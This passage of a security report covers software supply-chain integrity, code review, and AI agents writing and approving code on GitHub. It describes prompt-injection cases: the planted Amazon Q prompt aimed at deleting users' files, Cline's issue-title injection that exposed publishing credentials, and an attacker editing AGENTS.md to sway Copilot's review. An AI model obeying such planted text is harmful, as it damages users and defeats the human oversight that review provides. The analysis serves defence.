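3. He compiles this source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official one.
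4. He deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the installed copy, which puts both changes back. Thompson had read about this possibility in an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

A backdoor inserted by Thompson's compiler is harder to detect than the attack on SolarWinds. Comparing the hashes of source files could expose SUNSPOT's swap, but Thompson's compiler adds its backdoor while compiling the correct files. If both of SolarWinds' later pipelines used the same corrupted compiler, they could produce identical backdoored programs, and comparing those programs would reveal no difference. Exposing the backdoor would require a second, independent compiler.

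Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they don't trust, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. A signature helps identify those people. But SolarWinds' customers had correctly identified their supplier and still received a backdoor that its developers hadn't written.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A program's behavior can also change after release because of data it reads later. This happened to Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software for detecting attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon's sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer.

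CrowdStrike tests each new Windows version of its sensor and then submits it to Microsoft's certification program. Between versions, it sends out channel files, which contain patterns for recognizing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this material as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver." Certification tests use the channel files that exist at the time, so they can't cover later ones.

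In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch, partly because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read that input. The first patterns CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard, and they worked.

On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st position. Its validation program approved the file because the program was written to expect 21 inputs from the sensor. On customers' computers, the sensor had a list of only 20, so its attempt to read a 21st value went to an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

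Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024). TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports the same estimate from CrowdStrike. There was no attacker; CrowdStrike released the update "as part of regular operations," according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

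CrowdStrike protected its channel files against tampering. Its *Tech Analysis* (2024) reports that the sensor downloads them only from a server with the expected certificate and checks each file against its SHA-256 digest, then again before loading it. These checks couldn't prevent the failure, because the file was the one CrowdStrike had meant to send. The sensor was also genuine, and the same copy had been working until the new file arrived.

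Rice's theorem doesn't explain this failure. CrowdStrike compares the part of the sensor that processes these patterns to a specialized circuit, because it can't do general arithmetic or allocate memory. Checking whether a pattern needs more inputs than the sensor supplies only requires counting, and the validator used the wrong count. CrowdStrike has since corrected the count, added tests for every input, and begun sending new patterns to a small group of machines first.

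### Planted instructions in Amazon Q

CrowdStrike's patterns could only make the sensor compare values, but an AI agent can act on almost any text it reads. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes as an extension for the VS Code editor. In July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension with an attacker's code inside.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the project's build configuration had the wrong permissions. An attacker used it to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included that code. Tenable's entry *CVE-2025-8217* adds that the code ran when the extension started and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool.

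Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker wanted the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. It also reports that the code arrived in a pull request, but AWS's account of the token is probably more reliable because AWS investigated its own systems. AWS found that a syntax error stopped the attacker's code from working, so the code changed nothing in customers' environments.

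Unlike CrowdStrike's patterns, these instructions were inside the released file. But someone who found them still couldn't have told from the file alone what would happen, because that also depended on how a language model responded to the text and what the assistant had permission to do on each user's computer. The model might have refused to follow the instructions, or it might have deleted everything it could reach.

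An attacker doesn't need to get such text into a release. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges reports that text in a malicious file could steer Amazon Q or Kiro, another AWS coding tool, if the user had a chat open and the tool read the file. The tools could run commands such as `find` without asking for confirmation, and in some cases invisible characters could disguise the commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the software behind its plugins, which could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files once the user agreed to trust the project. All of these attacks could work on an unaltered copy of AWS's software.

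### Why signatures still matter

Customers still have reason to check signatures, because a signature can be statistical evidence about behavior if harmful files are less likely to have one.

Suppose a web search turns up 1,000 installers, of which 100 are malicious, and honest companies have signed 95% of the other 900. If criminals have signed only 5 of their 100 files, a customer who rejects every unsigned file is left with 860, and the malicious share falls from 10% to under 1% without her examining any of them. But if criminals have signed 95 of their files, she is left with 950, and the malicious share is still 10%.

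The benefit therefore depends on how hard it is for criminals to get signatures. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars, whereas RedVDS, a service that rented computers to criminals, cost as little as $24 a month. The customers probably wouldn't have paid so much if their victims' computers treated signed and unsigned software alike. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand of the group's certificates and seized its website. This made the business harder to run but didn't end it, and Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another company's signing service.

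None of this helps a customer choose between versions 2.4 and 2.4.1 of the monitor, because the company signs everything it releases.

A signature also narrows down who could have caused the harm. If version 2.4.1 has the company's valid signature, investigators can start with the people and machines that could use the company's key or change what it signed. Provenance can block some attacks by outsiders. In dependency confusion, an example SLSA gives, an attacker registers an impostor package and hopes that a build will fetch it instead of the real one. The attacker can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, so a customer who checks for it will reject the package.

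Signatures and digests also help with recalls. When Microsoft revokes one of Fox Tempest's certificates, computers that check for revocation can reject every file the group signed with it. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, so a revocation affects a small batch of files. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 of its extension and published the file's SHA-256 digest, which lets people search for exact copies. It also told users to update copies that other developers had modified. Those copies have different digests, so finding them requires searching for the malicious code itself.

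## How much do human reviewers catch?

Review before a merge is the only common gate at which a person may think about what a change will do. Teams rely on it to find flaws and deter dishonest colleagues, and they often treat approved code as safe. Good evidence shows that reviewers find some flaws, but there is little evidence that review deters insiders, because nobody can count the people who decided not to try. In experiments, reviewers often missed plainly visible flaws, so approved code is not necessarily safe.

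### Threats that SLSA leaves open

At its highest source level, SLSA requires two trusted people to agree to every change. Its threat list describes how a bad change can still get through, under "Render code review ineffective". The two people can collude, the author can write a "bugdoor" (a change that looks harmless but isn't), or the reviewer can approve the change without reading it (rubber stamping).

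SLSA states that it doesn't currently address collusion, tricked reviewers or rubber stamping. It suggests countering collusion by requiring more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns that the returns diminish. It has no suggestion for the other two.

SLSA does try to deal with changes that a reviewer can't read or doesn't see. In one example, an attacker hides a malicious message in a JPEG image, and the reviewer sees only a binary diff. SLSA wants the review tool to display the image and its embedded text instead. In another, a pull request contains a malicious commit and a second commit that undoes it. The reviewer sees only the net change, which has no malicious lines, but the malicious commit can still enter the branch's history, where somebody might later run it. A team can prevent this by combining the commits in each approved pull request into one. These measures let Omar see what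 he is approving, but he still has to understand it.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how much reviewers catch by planting flaws in a change and counting how many reviewers report them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. All participants knew the research was about code review, but not that it was about security.

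Eighty of them received a version with an SQL injection flaw. The program pasted an employee ID straight into a database query, so entering `' OR '1'='1` as the ID would produce a query that matched every employee. The other 66 received a version that accepted negative numbers where only positive ones made sense. An employee who booked minus five days of vacation, for instance, might end up with five extra. Both flaws come from unchecked input, but only SQL injection is a textbook example.

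Of the 80 participants shown the SQL injection, 52 found it, but only 14 of the 66 shown the negative-number flaw did. Braz and colleagues also put an ordinary bug in every version to check that participants were making an effort, and just over half found it.

The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 found it and 60 never did. Some of those 60 mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

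The warning and the second look may both have helped. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by giving different instructions to different groups. The 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change that registered users for a website. The change had two flaws: it wrote the user's private details to a log file when the database returned an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, a hash function that experts have long considered broken. One group received no special instructions, and another learned before starting that the researchers were interested in security.

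| Planted flaw | No mention of security | Asked to look for security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | Not tested separately |
| Negative number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | Not tested separately |
| Private details in a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Braz and colleagues report that in the second experiment, the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change if read as a ratio of probabilities. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. This is still a large effect for one instruction, and it suggests that many reviewers can recognize these flaws but aren't looking for them. One participant who missed the log flaw said he had been thinking about structure and readability. Another, who missed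 the MD5 flaw, assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment.

Two further groups were asked to look for security flaws and given a checklist, either 22 general items or seven tailored to this change. Neither checklist improved the results significantly. Even with the tailored one, 22 of 41 reviewers missed the private details in the log.

These percentages won't carry over directly to a working team. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, with nothing at stake except a $5 donation to charity. Omar might do better because he knows the monitor and will have to deal with its faults. But he might also do worse, because he may have a dozen other changes waiting, while the participants had only one small change to read and the researchers discarded the results of people who hadn't made a serious attempt.

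Reviewers hired specifically to look for security flaws can miss them too. In an earlier experiment, researchers paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate.

Adding a few reviewers can still leave a large chance of missing a flaw. Suppose each reviewer has a 21% chance of noticing the negative-number flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices it is 38% with two reviewers and doesn't pass 90% until there are ten. Real reviewers aren't independent. If Omar and Priya both read for style and assume the security team will check the rest, Priya's approval adds almost nothing to Omar's.

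### Flaws that escape real reviews

Reviewers describe their habits differently depending on how they are asked. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they look for during review, only nine mentioned security. After the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. The experiments suggest that the first answer is closer to what reviewers do.

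Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must review every change, to learn how reviews that identify a vulnerability differ from those that miss one. They note that peer review is effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but that many projects with mandatory review still discover a large number of them after release.

Reviewers also rarely discuss security. Braz and colleagues cite research on Chromium, the related browser project, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. They also cite several studies that associate more reviewers with more secure software, and one on Chromium that found files with more reviewers were more likely to have vulnerabilities. The extra reviewers probably didn't cause the vulnerabilities, since teams may send their riskiest files to more people. In the same study, files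 were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes, which is more consistent with the experiments than judging a review by its number of approvals.

### Hypocrite commits

Unlike anyone in those experiments, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota disguised flaws to get them past particular reviewers, the developers of the Linux kernel. In August 2020, they used false names to email small patches that each appeared to fix a minor problem but were meant to introduce a worse one, such as releasing memory that another part of the kernel still uses. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". According to their paper, they planned to reveal each flaw before anyone merged the patch.

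Kernel developers objected that they had never agreed to take part in an experiment and that it wasted their limited time. A mistake could also have put a real vulnerability into software that runs on a huge number of machines. The university's ethics board had decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects, although its purpose was to test whether people could be fooled.

In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that the kernel would stop accepting the university's contributions, and he began removing earlier ones. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

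That May, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and reported that developers had rejected or ignored every hypocrite commit that was actually faulty. This is evidence that careful reviewers can stop disguised flaws, but five patches are too few to estimate how often reviewers would succeed.

The investigation also produced a larger, unplanned sample. Developers re-examined 435 of the university's commits, nearly all ordinary contributions that reviewers had accepted in good faith. They found 39 that still needed fixing and another 25 that later commits had already corrected, so about 15% had been faulty when merged. These contributors may not have been typical, but reviewers had missed dozens of their honest mistakes using the same process that stopped a handful of deliberate flaws.

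### Does review deter insiders?

Wu and Lu risked little by sending bad patches under false names, since a rejected patch could be traced only to an invented person. A company employee has more to lose. If Dana proposes a malicious line under her own account, there is already evidence against her when Omar asks what the line is for.

SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with repository access pushed a malicious commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. SLSA claims that two-person review "could have caught" the change. That is reasonable, because the contractor didn't need anyone's approval. Under mandatory review, the contractor would have had to find an accomplice, take over a second account or disguise the change well enough to fool a colleague.

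Review makes an insider's attack harder and riskier, which probably deters some insiders. But the SushiSwap attack happened without review, and nobody knows what the contractor would have done if there had been one. The argument for deterrence rests on incentives, which depend on the reviewer reading the change. An insider who knows that Omar approves everything within a minute has much less to fear.

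### A company that doubled its pull requests

AI tools can increase the number of code changes much faster than a company can find people to review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

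The company reached the target after ten months. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but He and colleagues couldn't observe how it applied the label. That figure is the share of pull requests the company attributed to AI, not the share of lines that AI wrote.

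The company's total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

Applying the human-review percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

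| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share with comments fell by almost half. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A careful reviewer may leave no comment, since a good one-line change may need no discussion. Still, careful approvals are harder to tell from rubber stamps when the typical reviewer gives twice as many silent approvals a month and no more comments.

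At very high volume, changes can also go out of date before reviewers finish reading them. SLSA describes a team that tries to merge 60 changes an hour into one branch. The branch changes about once a minute, so a reviewer has only about a minute to read each new comparison against it. SLSA's solution is to collect approved changes on a separate branch and merge them into the main branch together. This keeps the main branch stable for longer, but reviewers still have 60 changes an hour to read.

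### Why a flat revert rate proves little

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble, so one might expect more reverts if weaker review had let in many more bad changes. The share of pull requests that merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat.

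The merge rate can't settle the matter because lenient reviewers also approve good changes. Reverts are better evidence, but they count only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Suppose 20 of a team's next 1,000 pull requests have serious flaws:

- With careful review, reviewers stop 10 and the other 10 merge. Engineers notice 5 of those and revert them, which leaves 5 in production.
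- With hurried review, reviewers stop only 4 and 16 merge. The engineers are busier too, so they again notice and revert 5, which leaves 11 in production.

The team reverts five changes in both cases, but the second case leaves more than twice as many flaws in the program. The unnoticed flaws can also be the worst. An engineer woken every night by the monitor will probably revert Dana's five-second timeout, but nobody has a reason to revert the thief's line, which quietly copies the server list.

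Growth in volume can also hide an increase in reverts. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer at the company rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts became a smaller share of the total. Developers can also repair a flaw with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers looked for such repairs and found that authors weren't more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they could check only whether the same author opened a fix in the same repository within two weeks, not whether the fix touched the same code.

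It is also possible that quality did hold steady, because the AI tools wrote better code or the automated reviewers caught what people missed. Even so, the company's own records show that human scrutiny fell. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but can't rule out hidden defects or problems that take longer to appear.

### Pull requests written by agents

One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical, so public repositories are a useful comparison. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno et al., 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev, a dataset of changes by people and AI agents. Earlier research had reported that projects merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. The paper found that, for both people's and agents' pull requests, characteristics of the submitter were the strongest predictors of whether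 a pull request merged.

Favoring experienced contributors could be sensible, since they often do better work and reviewers have limited time. It also means that acceptance partly reflects trust in the submitter. A thief who uses Dana's account benefits from her reputation.

Measures of speed and discussion are harder to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents with human developers and found that projects merged pull requests from all five agents faster, on average, than those from people. But pull requests from four of the agents also received more comments, which the paper takes as a sign that reviewers engage with them more actively. This holds only if people wrote the comments, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of them.

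He and his colleagues also found the opposite on speed. After the company set its target, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. A comparison across public projects mixes different kinds of work, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* itself suggests that people may give Codex, the agent with the fastest merges, simpler and better-defined tasks. Neither result shows how many flaws the reviewers found. Measuring that would require planting flaws, as Braz and her colleagues did in their experiments.

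Some agent-assisted work gets no visible review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most pull requests produced jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who didn't own any of the code they were changing. Such contributors waited longer than core members for a merge when they worked without AI, but when they used AI, their changes were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. Small, routine fixes might explain part of this, but lighter review is hard to justify when a contributor doesn't know the code and relies on an AI tool.

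The decline isn't universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. It found traces of AI in 17% of their pull requests by the end of the study period, which is probably an undercount because AI help often leaves no trace. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, the same as in early 2024. For those with traces, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few very active people account for much of it.

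Review was rarest among the contributors whom *Comprehension Audits* calls "fleet operators", whose work showed much stronger signs of automation. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests in the full sample, and about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. AI agents can't fully explain the low rate, because the group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

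## Who counts as the second reviewer when an agent writes the change?

Two-party review protects the monitor because Dana and Omar are different people and either of them can refuse. Suppose Dana asks an AI agent to change the timeout and then approves the agent's work. The change involves two accounts but only one person, who decided both what to request and whether to accept it.

GitHub blocks that shortcut. But since September 2026 it has let teams count approvals from its AI reviewer, so in some repositories a change can merge with only one person involved.

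### Whose name goes on the agent's work

Some agents have their own accounts. When Copilot cloud agent makes a commit, GitHub lists Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author. The commit is signed, GitHub marks it "Verified", and its message links to the agent's session log. An investigator can therefore find out who made the request and what the agent did, which is more than they could learn from most commits by people. The signature shows that the commit came from Copilot and hasn't been altered since, but not that the change does what the person who requested it wanted.

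Other agents use a person's account. If Dana runs a coding agent on her laptop, it can use her Git settings and GitHub login. The commit then names Dana as its author, and GitHub records an ordinary push from her. Omar still has to approve the change, but he can't tell from the record whether Dana wrote it, read it, or did neither. If Omar also uses an agent to work through his review queue with his login, the record will show that two people agreed to the change, even if neither has read it.

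An agent can also start on a schedule or after an event, without anyone asking. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve them. Suppose Priya set one up in March to look for outdated settings every night, and one night in September it proposes the five-second timeout. The pull request is in Priya's name, but she was asleep and hadn't thought about the automation since March, so Omar may be the first person to learn of the change.

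If an event starts the automation, text from a stranger could become part of the agent's prompt. By default, GitHub ignores events from users without write access, although a team can choose to accept them. The automation's creator also chooses its tools, which limits what a stranger's text could make it do.

In each of these arrangements, Omar is a genuine second account holder. The weakness is that the other person, who is on record as responsible for the change, may not have looked at it.

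### GitHub's rules for Copilot as author

If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the pull request doesn't count, so someone else has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. In effect, GitHub treats the requester as the author, which is sensible because the requester had as much control over the change as if they had typed it.

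Copilot cloud agent can't approve or merge pull requests either, and it can't mark its own drafts as ready for review. GitHub says a human must review and merge them. But if a repository requires no approvals, Dana could apparently be that human.

The rule applies to the person who asked for the pull request, but anyone with write access can give the agent further instructions by mentioning `@copilot` in a comment. Suppose Dana requests the new timeout, and Omar then comments that Copilot should also send the server list to an outside address. Copilot pushes a commit with Omar as co-author, and Omar approves the pull request. GitHub doesn't state whether his approval counts. Requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push might not help, because Copilot pushed last. This resembles the earlier case in which Omar pushed a commit to Dana's branch and then approved it, except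 that now he only had to write a comment.

By default, workflows on the agent's pull request also wait until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced that administrators could turn off this wait, because it delays test results for the agent's code.

The click that lets the agent's code run isn't a second review, because anyone with write access can give it, seemingly including Dana, and it doesn't allow the code to merge. But it may be the only time a person has to act before the agent's code runs in a workflow that can read secrets. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert, before clicking, to changes in the folder that holds the workflow files. If an administrator has turned off the requirement to click, a workflow that the agent has rewritten can run before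 anyone sees it.

### Can Copilot approve Copilot's work?

As recently as July 2026, Copilot code review left only "Comment" reviews, which did not count as approvals. The new option is in preview and off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or leave the decision to their organizations. Organization administrators can turn it on or off for all their repositories, turn it on for some, or let each repository's administrators decide.

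According to GitHub, when the option is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the repository's rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". So if the monitor's repository requires one approval, Dana can write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without another person seeing it. She can do the same with a change that an agent on her laptop wrote under her name.

GitHub doesn't state whether Copilot's approval also counts on a pull request that Copilot cloud agent wrote, but two of its announcements suggest that it might. In August, GitHub extended full automatic reviews to the cloud agent's pull requests, and since September every Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. Neither announcement makes an exception for Copilot's own work.

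The best contrary evidence is GitHub's statement that a human must review the cloud agent's pull requests, but GitHub wrote that before Copilot could approve anything. The ban on approvals by the cloud agent doesn't settle the question either, because the reviewer is a separate product, named `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]` in GitHub's API. If GitHub treats the two as different accounts, its rule against approving one's own pull request wouldn't apply. A team can find out by testing this on a harmless change before turning the option on for anything important.

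### Instructions that arrive with the change

A team can put instructions in its repository that tell Copilot what to look for when it reviews a pull request. Copilot reads these instructions from the branch under review, not the branch the change will merge into. GitHub presents this as a convenience because developers can test new instructions before merging them.

It also means that whoever writes the change can edit the reviewer's instructions. Suppose the thief uses Dana's account to add the line that sends him the server list, and in the same pull request adds a sentence to `AGENTS.md`, one of the instruction files, saying that the security team requires this line and reviewers should not question it. Omar would see both edits, and the second might well make him more suspicious of the first. Copilot would read the thief's sentence as part of its review instructions. GitHub doesn't say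 whether such a sentence could change Copilot's decision to approve.

A team can reduce this risk by leaving the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, so that a person should have to look at any pull request that edits them. The team would need to exclude several files and folders, because Copilot code review also reads `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `REVIEW.md`, `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, a folder of path-specific instructions, and a folder of "skills", which are reusable instructions for specific tasks.

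### SLSA's two answers about robots

SLSA's highest source level requires two trusted persons, and a trusted person must be human, so Copilot can't be one of them, whatever GitHub's settings allow. SLSA is less clear about changes that automation writes, because two parts of version 1.2 conflict.

SLSA's threat list describes a robot that generates a file and may submit it without review. An attacker takes over the robot and submits malicious code. SLSA's solution is to require two-person review for such changes, "ignoring the robot". If the company applied this to Copilot's pull requests, Dana and Omar would both have to review them.

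The requirements are more lenient. They let an organization grant a trusted robot "a perpetual exception to a policy", for example by allowing a bot to merge a change that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA suggests Dependabot and bots that move code from one repository to another as candidates.

The two passages are hard to reconcile, even if the exception is for robots nobody can influence alone and the threat list is about a robot that an attacker has taken over. A company can't know in advance which robots an attacker will take over, and the threat list explicitly covers all changes, "even changes authored by robots". Another entry in the list recommends removing exceptions altogether. In its example, a company exempts documentation from review, so an attacker submits a malicious program named `help.md`.

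A project can presumably claim a level if it meets the requirements, so a company that exempts Dependabot could still claim level 4. A customer who had read only the threat list would wrongly conclude that two people had reviewed every change.

SLSA seems to have found this question difficult from the start. An early threat list required human review of robots' changes, but SLSA noted that this might not be practical and asked whether to exempt locked-down robots. A later working draft defined a trusted robot as automation authorized to "propose and/or approve changes". That definition would have covered an AI reviewer, but version 1.2 no longer mentions approving.

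The table compares GitHub's rules with SLSA's, assuming that the repository requires one approval and has given no robot an exception.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | On GitHub | Two trusted persons under SLSA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, by hand | Omar | Can merge | Yes |
| An agent using Dana's account | Omar | Can merge | Yes on the record, even if Dana never read it |
| Copilot, at Dana's request | Dana | Blocked | No |
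| Copilot, at Dana's request | Omar | Can merge | Only if Dana counts as the uploader |
| Copilot, at Dana's request | Dana and Omar | Can merge | Yes |
| Copilot, through Priya's automation | Omar | Can merge | Only if Priya counts as the uploader |
| Dana, by hand | Copilot | Can merge if the team has turned on Copilot approvals | No |
| Copilot, at Dana's request | Copilot | Not stated | No |

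Requiring two approvals would make GitHub's rule stricter than the one in SLSA's threat list. GitHub would still discard Dana's approval of the change she requested, so Omar and Priya would both have to approve it, and a small team may not have a third person.

### Is an agent a trusted robot?

If an AI agent counts as a trusted robot, a company can exempt it from two-party review and still claim SLSA's highest source level. Under SLSA's definition, the organization must authorize the robot to act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or codebase. The answer that follows is this report's analysis, not an SLSA ruling.

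Copilot cloud agent does reasonably well on the defined contexts because it can push to only one branch and can't run Git commands such as `git push` directly. It also does well on identity, because GitHub runs the account and Dana can't sign in as Copilot. An agent that uses Dana's login fails on identity because it has none of its own.

The codebase condition is harder to apply. Dana can't alter the agent's program or the language model behind it, so Copilot passes on a literal reading. But the point of the condition is surely that no single person should control what the robot does. Protecting the code largely achieves this for ordinary automation, but Dana can control what Copilot writes by typing a prompt.

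Other people's text can influence an agent too, and GitHub filters some of it. The agent never receives comments from people without write access, and GitHub strips hidden text, such as HTML comments, from the issues and comments the agent does receive. This keeps out many strangers, but a colleague with write access can still influence the agent, and two-party review is supposed to check that colleague.

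Outsiders can influence Dependabot too. A stranger who publishes a malicious version of a package may get Dependabot to propose it, and that version can do serious damage. But the stranger can't get Dependabot to rewrite the monitor's login code, because it usually proposes a new version number. An agent that accepts free-form requests can propose almost anything.

So an agent like Copilot doesn't meet the definition in any sense that would justify the exemption. A more restricted agent might, if the company kept its prompt in a protected file, let it read only reviewed files from the main branch, and limited its edits to the monitor's translations. Nobody at the company could then steer it alone. But the vendor could still change its behavior by updating the model, so even this case is debatable.

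### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

A security failure at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, shows why an untouched codebase isn't enough. In December 2025 Cline set up a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted issues filed on GitHub. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that any GitHub user could open an issue, that Claude could run commands, and that instructions in an issue's title could make it run an attacker's code. An attacker could do this without altering the agent's program or taking over its account.

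The workflow could read Cline's source code but not change it. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to Cline's publishing credentials. Attackers used the same weakness against TanStack three months after Cline's bad release.

A security researcher reported the problem on January 1, 2026, but Cline did nothing until he published it on February 9. The company then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On February 17, an outsider used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. Cline took about eight hours to release a corrected version. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads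 in that time.

According to Rizwan, OpenClaw is a legitimate project that poses no security risk, and the outsider changed nothing else in the package except its version number. Users were lucky, because the outsider could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

Two-party review couldn't have stopped the release, because the agent never proposed a change to Cline's code. Rizwan reports that every commit to the main branch came from an authorized team member or from a contributor whose change had been reviewed. An agent restricted to reading code and sorting issues can still be unsafe, even though it can't merge changes. Rizwan concludes that giving a model command-line access while it processes text from strangers is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

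### When both reviewers miss the same flaw

How much a second reviewer helps against honest mistakes depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a flaw with probability m. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is m². If the misses have a correlation of r, the chance is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

At r = 0, the second term is zero. At r = 1, the sum is m, because the second reviewer misses the same flaws as the first. The table shows the result for 1,000 flaws when each reviewer misses 30% of them.

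| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss | Flaws that get through | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 90 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 195 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 300 | 0% |

Two reviewers' misses can correlate even if neither influences the other, because some flaws are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious, and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are subtle, and each misses 50%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. Both miss 1% of the obvious flaws and 25% of the subtle ones, which averages 13%, compared with 9% if their overall misses were independent. The correlation is about 0.19.

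Two copies of one language model have much more in common than two people do, and even different models can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Using another vendor's model as the reviewer may therefore help less than hoped. The 60% is not a value for r in the formula above, and the study didn't test code review.

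Copilot's own process makes the overlap worse. Before the cloud agent finishes a pull request, Copilot code review checks the code, and the agent tries to fix any problems the review finds. This removes many of the flaws that Copilot code review can recognize, so if it reviews the pull request again, the remaining flaws are mostly of the kind it has just missed. It might still find a few, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice, but its approval would add much less than a first review from somebody else.

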